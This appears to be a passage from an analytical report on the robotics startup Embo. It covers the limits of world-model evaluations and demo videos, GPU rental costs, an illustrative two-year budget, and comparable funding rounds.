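A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted success rates are right. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, but 50%, 70% and 90% in the model. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is 30 points too high. Policies that differ this much are also fairly easy to rank. A developer choosing between versions with success rates of 70% and 73% needs far more precision.

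World models tend to be too generous to weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared world models with a physics simulator and found that existing ones often turned failed grasps into successes. The relationship for these models was roughly

predicted success = 0.919 × correct success + 0.087

A policy that succeeded 10% of the time would therefore score about 18%, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would score about 91%. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

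Running a world model with less computation can put robot policies in the wrong order. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the policy Octo ranked above OpenVLA in some world models that used only two steps to generate each prediction, although OpenVLA does better on real robots.

A more serious problem arises when the policy and the world model have the same blind spots. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 situations, and the world model would show success in 10 of the 100 even if the policy failed. If the two sets are unrelated, they will overlap in about one situation, and the test will reveal about nine of the ten failures. If they are the same situations, the test will reveal none.

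If Embo tested a policy in the same world model that trained it, a grip that exploited the model's mistakes in training would also pass the test. A second world model may not help much if it learned from similar videos. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several VLAs and DreamZero in simulation and found that policies with different designs failed in highly correlated ways. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and none could keep track of objects that had gone out of sight.

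World models are still useful for discarding bad versions of a policy before a real test. Their scores are more trustworthy if the model learned from many real failures and its developers have recently checked it against real robots. If developers claim that a policy works in unfamiliar homes, they should run those checks in unfamiliar homes too.

### How demonstration videos mislead

Embo's first public results may well be videos. A single clip shows that a robot can do a task but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. DreamZero's online gallery covers an impressive range of more than 100 additional tasks, such as popping a balloon and pressing a lift button, but it doesn't replace the success rates from the structured tests.

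A person may also be controlling the robot in a video. In January 2024 Tesla released a video of its Optimus humanoid folding a shirt, and Elon Musk then said the robot couldn't yet do this autonomously. A person may also be helping in ways that are harder to see, such as by giving spoken instructions in a video with no sound.

Sped-up video hides pauses and clumsy movements. At four times normal speed, an eight-minute job plays in two minutes, and a long hesitation over a mug looks like a brief adjustment. Reported speeds also need careful reading. *ALOE*, for example, leaves out the time people spend resetting the scene.

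A more informative video would show consecutive attempts in one continuous shot, at normal speed, with a clock in view. If the first ten attempts all succeeded, the true success rate would probably be at least 74%. That calculation fails if the company recorded several sets of ten and published the best one.

### A checklist for Embo's first results

- How many buildings did the test include, and had Embo recorded any data in them?
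- Who chose the tasks, objects and instructions, and did they fix them before the first attempt?
- Did the robot get any demonstrations or extra training for those tasks or rooms?
- How many attempts were there, and does the total include the ones that people stopped?
- Does the score measure completed tasks or partial progress?
- How often did someone coach the robot, steer it or reset the scene?
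- How often did something slip or stick, and how often did the robot recover by itself?
- Did competing systems use the same robot and get suitable training data?
- If the score comes from a world model, did the same model train the policy?
- Is the video uncut and at normal speed, and how many other takes were there?

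## What $110 million can pay for

Embo has published no budget, so outsiders can only estimate what its $110 million can pay for. Computing is probably the largest cost, and it is the easiest to price because companies rent GPUs by the hour.

### The price of a GPU

Renting 1,000 GPUs around the clock for a year, at an assumed $2 per GPU per hour, costs about $17.5 million (1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2). Late-2026 rents are higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists prices for four Nvidia models on 28 November, five days after Embo announced its funding round.

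| GPU | Rent per hour | 1,000 GPUs for a year | How long $110 million would pay for 70,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any, at the assumed price | $2.00 | $17.5 million | 33 days |
| H100 | $2.95 | $25.8 million | 22 days |
| H200 | $6.88 | $60.3 million | 10 days |
| B200 | $9.52 | $83.4 million | 7 days |
| B300 | $10.85 | $95.0 million | 6 days |

Embo says its team previously "developed the infrastructure to train multimodal models" on 70,000 GPUs. The team did that work for earlier employers, who presumably paid for the machines, and the GPUs may not all have been used in a single training run. Even if Embo spent the whole round on computing, it could rent only about 4,300 H100s or 1,300 B200s for a year. The team's experience is still useful, because a long training run on 1,000 GPUs also needs software that keeps it going when machines fail.

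A B200 is rated for a little over twice as many calculations per second as an H100, but it rents for more than three times as much. The H100 is therefore better value unless a model needs the B200's larger memory.

These prices are only a rough guide. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rent at $3.53 an hour. A company renting 1,000 H100s for a year would pay about $7 million more at the advertised price than at the $2.74 transaction price.

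Rents also rose steeply while Embo was raising its money. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put the B200's rental price at $2.31 an hour in early March 2026, when The Information reported Embo's funding talks, and at $4.95 six weeks later. If those figures are comparable with the November price, $110 million would have bought about 48 million B200 hours in March but only 12 million in November. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a large group of GPUs to buying drugs. If Embo signed a long contract in the spring, it may be paying much less than the current price, but it hasn't disclosed any contract.

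The shortage may be easing. Some GPU brokers have noticed that a few companies rented more servers than they need, which The Information also reports in its headline, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. This makes a long contract at November's prices risky.

### How much training that buys

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained the two-billion-parameter Dreamer 4 on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. If a TPU cost as much to rent as an H100, a month on 1,024 of them would cost about $2.2 million, or 2% of Embo's round. At that price, Embo could afford to repeat its founders' published work many times.

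Pretraining "at internet scale" costs far more. A common rule of thumb for transformers, the type of network used in Dreamer 4, is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose Embo trained a 14-billion-parameter model, the size of Nvidia's DreamZero, and kept Dreamer 4's 20 frames a second and 256 tokens per frame. An hour of video would contain about 18 million tokens, and a million hours about 18 trillion. Training on all of them once would take roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so the run would need a little over a million GPU-hours and cost about $3.2 million.

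Training on 100 million hours of video would cost about $320 million, nearly three times Embo's $110 million round. Rhoda already pretrains on more than 100 million hours. Embo could reduce the cost by showing its model fewer frames per second or compressing them more, but both remove detail that a robot may need in order to notice that a mug is slipping.

Practice inside the finished model is cheap by comparison. Dreamer 4 generates about 21 frames a second on one H100, so an hour of imagined experience costs about $2.80 at the November price. An hour from a model seven times as large might cost $20. Generating many rollouts at once should reduce both costs, but updating the policy adds to them.

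### An illustrative two-year budget

The estimate below assumes that Embo wants the money to last two years.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | 1,000 H100s at $2.95 an hour | $51.7 million |
| Researchers and engineers | 40 people at $500,000 a year each | $40.0 million |
| Robot operators | 40 people working 2,000 hours a year at $40 an hour | $6.4 million |
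| Humanoids | 20 at $74,000 each, and the same again for repairs and spare parts | $3.0 million |
| Everything else | Offices, video storage and licences, legal work | $8.0 million |
| Total | | $109.1 million |

Only some of these numbers rest on evidence. The robot price comes from The Next Web's *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*, which reports that Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders worth nearly $2.5 billion, or just under $74,000 each. Nobody outside the company has verified the orders, and Embo may use a very different robot. The number of operators comes from the San Francisco job advertisement that describes two people per robot. The pay figures, the size of the team and the last item are guesses.

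The estimate depends most on assumed pay. If researchers and engineers cost $1 million a year each, Embo could afford only about 240 H100s. Startups usually save cash by paying partly in shares, but a team from Google DeepMind and Meta will have other high-paying options.

Robots and operators together take up less than a tenth of this budget. If half of each shift produced usable recordings, the 20 robots would record 40,000 hours in two years, twice as many as LingBot-VLA was trained on. Each recorded hour would cost about $235, around 80 times as much as an hour of imagined practice in a model like Dreamer 4. But, as Levine pointed out, imagined practice adds no new information about the world.

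Doubling the fleet and its operators would cost another $9.4 million, the same as renting about 180 H100s for two years. Spending that money on robots instead of GPUs would probably be a good trade, because current video models predict friction and free fall badly. But the estimate doesn't include the cost of moving robots between many homes, and Embo needs data from a variety of homes more than it needs extra hours in one building.

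### How the round compares with others

Companies with related plans have raised from tens of millions of dollars to more than a billion. A Series A is normally the next large round after the seed.

| Company | Raised | Stage | What it sells or plans to sell | Product when it announced the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Unstated | World models that predict abstract representations | None announced |
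| Rhoda AI | $450 million | Series A | Software that turns predicted video into robot actions | Launched with the round |
| Humanoid | $152 million | Series A | Wheeled and two-legged robots | Prototypes, none shipped commercially |
| General Intuition | $133.7 million | Seed | World models | In development |
| Embo | $110 million | Seed | Software for humanoid robots | None |
| Genesis AI | $105 million | Unstated | A robot model and a platform for other developers | In development |
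| Veeda | $90 million | Seed | Simulated places for training robots | None announced |
| Enigma | $71 million | Seed | Robot models and ways for people to control them | Early work with partners |

The AMI figure comes from *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), which Cathay Capital, a co-leader of the round, published in March. The lead investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the investment, so new investors received about 23% of the company. AMI raised more than nine times as much as Embo, for what its announcement calls long-term research.

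Rhoda is a later-stage company. According to Remix Reality's *Rhoda AI Raises $450M And Launches Video-Driven Robot Intelligence Platform* (2026), it had already worked in secret for 18 months and will use part of its money to expand its work with industrial partners. Genesis gave its own figure in a July 2025 press release (Genesis AI, 2025), where it also promised to collect real robot data on a large scale.

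Veeda is the closest match in age and size. SiliconANGLE's *Sanja Fidler’s world model startup Veeda AI raises $90M in seed funding* (2026) reported in August that the company was three months old. Its founder led an Nvidia research laboratory in Toronto. She wants to supply the whole robotics industry with simulated environments for training robots, while Embo wants to supply the software that controls the robot. Enigma is further along with customers. CTech's *Israeli AI robotics startup Enigma emerges from stealth* reports that it already works with partners in entertainment, retail and healthcare.

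Companies with broader or more advanced businesses have raised more than Embo. SiliconANGLE lists $500 million for World Labs, $300 million for Decart and $750 million for the self-driving truck company Waabi, all in 2026. Air Street Press' *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models* reports that Odyssey is now valued at $1.45 billion. Among robot makers, The Next Web reports $520 million for Apptronik in February and more than $1 billion for Neura Robotics in June.

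Faisal calls Embo's round "one of the largest seed financings ever raised for a robotics AI company". That is plausible, since it is larger than Veeda's and Enigma's, and slightly larger than Genesis's if that counts as a seed round. But General Intuition, which also builds world models, raised a larger seed round of $133.7 million, according to *World Models*, an essay the venture capital writer Packy McCormick wrote with a member of that company. AMI's first big round was far larger than Embo's, if it also counts as a seed round.

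The label means less than it used to, because no rule separates a large seed round from a Series A. By July 2026, $100 million was an ordinary amount for a new company in this field to seek. The Information reported that One World AI, which a Google DeepMind researcher founded that year, was discussing a round of that size.

### Why investors pay before there is a product

Investors in both Veeda and Embo were mainly paying for researchers. Veeda's investors had only three months of results to go on, and Embo's had little more. Few people have trained large video models, and fewer have also trained agents inside them. Hafner and Yan have published work on both. If an investor waits for a working robot, someone else may fund the team first, or a large AI company may hire it.

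Investors also hope that more computing will produce better robots, as it produced better language models. a16z has argued that today's successful startups need far more capital than earlier ones did, often from the start. It thinks companies in 2021 had too much money and spent it on selling weak products, while today's companies spend it on research and equipment.

The argument fits Embo, whose main costs before it has a product are likely to be researchers and GPUs. But it also serves a16z's interests, because venture firms usually charge fees based on the size of their funds. As evidence that funds haven't grown too large, the firm points out that the biggest ones haven't had bad returns. Such funds often take ten years or more to pay out, so it is too early to judge the recent ones. The evidence that scale helps robots is mixed. A larger video model helped DreamZero, but making Wan larger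 didn't improve how well it modeled physics.

Estimates of the possible market differ greatly. Genesis AI puts the contribution of physical labour to the world economy at $30 trillion to $40 trillion, and says more than 95% of it is not yet automated. The Next Web cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of about $38 billion for the humanoid robot market in 2035, roughly a thousand times less. The Genesis figure includes work that robots might do someday. The Goldman Sachs forecast is more relevant to a company that has to raise money again in about two years, because it covers only robots that companies might sell within nine years.

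Even a small chance at such a market can justify the investment. Suppose Embo's investors together received 20% of the company, and later rounds reduce their share to 10%. If Embo succeeds with probability *p* and is then worth *V*, their expected payout is

p × 0.10 × V

With a 5% chance of success, the investors break even on average if a successful Embo is worth $22 billion, and triple their money if it is worth $66 billion. Private investors have already valued the robot maker Figure at $39 billion. So a sensible investor could back Embo even while expecting it to fail.

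The loss would also be small for a16z. The firm recently raised more than $15 billion, according to its *About Us* page. Even if it had supplied all of Embo's $110 million, that would have been about 0.7% of that amount.

Khosla Ventures has diversified even more visibly. Besides Embo, it has invested in Genesis, Rhoda, Veeda and Waabi, which disagree about how to train machines. Khosla doesn't need Embo's method to be the right one, so a famous investor's backing is weak evidence that the method works.

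### Reasons for doubt

Embo has no known revenue. On the illustrative budget, it would have to raise more money or start selling something by late 2028, and investors in a second round will probably ask for results on robots. Orders wouldn't fully solve this. Humanoid reached a valuation of over $1 billion before it shipped a commercial robot, and The Next Web calls the sector's gap between valuations and revenue one of the widest in venture capital.

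Embo could also earn less from selling robot software than it spends building it. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes this problem among companies that sell language models. Their computing costs have risen while their prices have collapsed, partly because of cheap open models and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for customers. Nvidia already gives away its Cosmos world models. If a free model becomes good enough for a robot to load a dishwasher, a robot maker may not want to pay Embo much for a better one.

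Better-funded rivals can train larger models, run more robots and survive more mistakes. If AMI divided its spending the same way, it could rent more than 9,000 H100s for two years. Money doesn't decide everything. Dreamer 4 beat a VLA built on a far more heavily trained model, though only in Minecraft. But a rival with ten times the money can also copy any method Embo publishes.

Nvidia's role is awkward because it is both an investor in Embo and the maker of the GPUs that Embo will probably rent. In the illustrative budget, nearly half the money goes to computing, and some of that reaches Nvidia through the cloud companies that buy its chips. These sums are tiny compared with Nvidia's total sales, so they are unlikely to be its main motive for investing. Nvidia benefits more broadly if anybody finds a way to use more computing in robotics. It has also invested in AMI, and its own Cosmos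 and GR00T models compete with what Embo plans, so its investment shows support for the field more than for Embo.

Investors' enthusiasm for world models can change quickly. In The Information's account of Chinese startups, the founder Hongyuan Lu recalls that investors turned down a world-model company about a year earlier because they wanted apps built on AI agents. In 2026, investors were sending friend requests, and Lu's company, FaceMind, raised $20 million. The technology had improved by then, but probably not enough to explain the change in enthusiasm.

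### Raising money while AI shares fell

Embo announced its round during a sharp fall in AI shares. Phillips links the fall to impatience about profits, and expects that higher borrowing costs and opposition to new data centres will make AI even more expensive to provide. In the week of Embo's announcement, AI shares swung sharply on Wednesday and the Nasdaq 100 rose 2.6% on Friday.

Investors had been discussing a round of this size for Embo since March and may have agreed on the price long before November. Companies often announce a round weeks or months after investors commit, so the timing of the announcement doesn't mean that investors chose Embo during a slump. Veeda announced its round in August, so neither round is a good test of what a similar company could raise in December.

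The effect on private rounds is still unclear. A private company's valuation usually changes only when it sells shares, so a fall in the stock market can take months to affect it. Venture firms that raised funds recently still have money to invest. But they hope to sell their stakes eventually, often through a stock market listing, and lower share prices reduce what they can expect to get.

A longer slump could help Embo at first, because it has just raised its money and GPU rents would fall if other AI companies cut their spending. At $2 an hour, the 1,000 H100s in the illustrative budget would cost about $35 million over two years instead of $52 million, and the saving would pay for the robots and operators almost twice over. The slump would become a danger when Embo had to raise money again.
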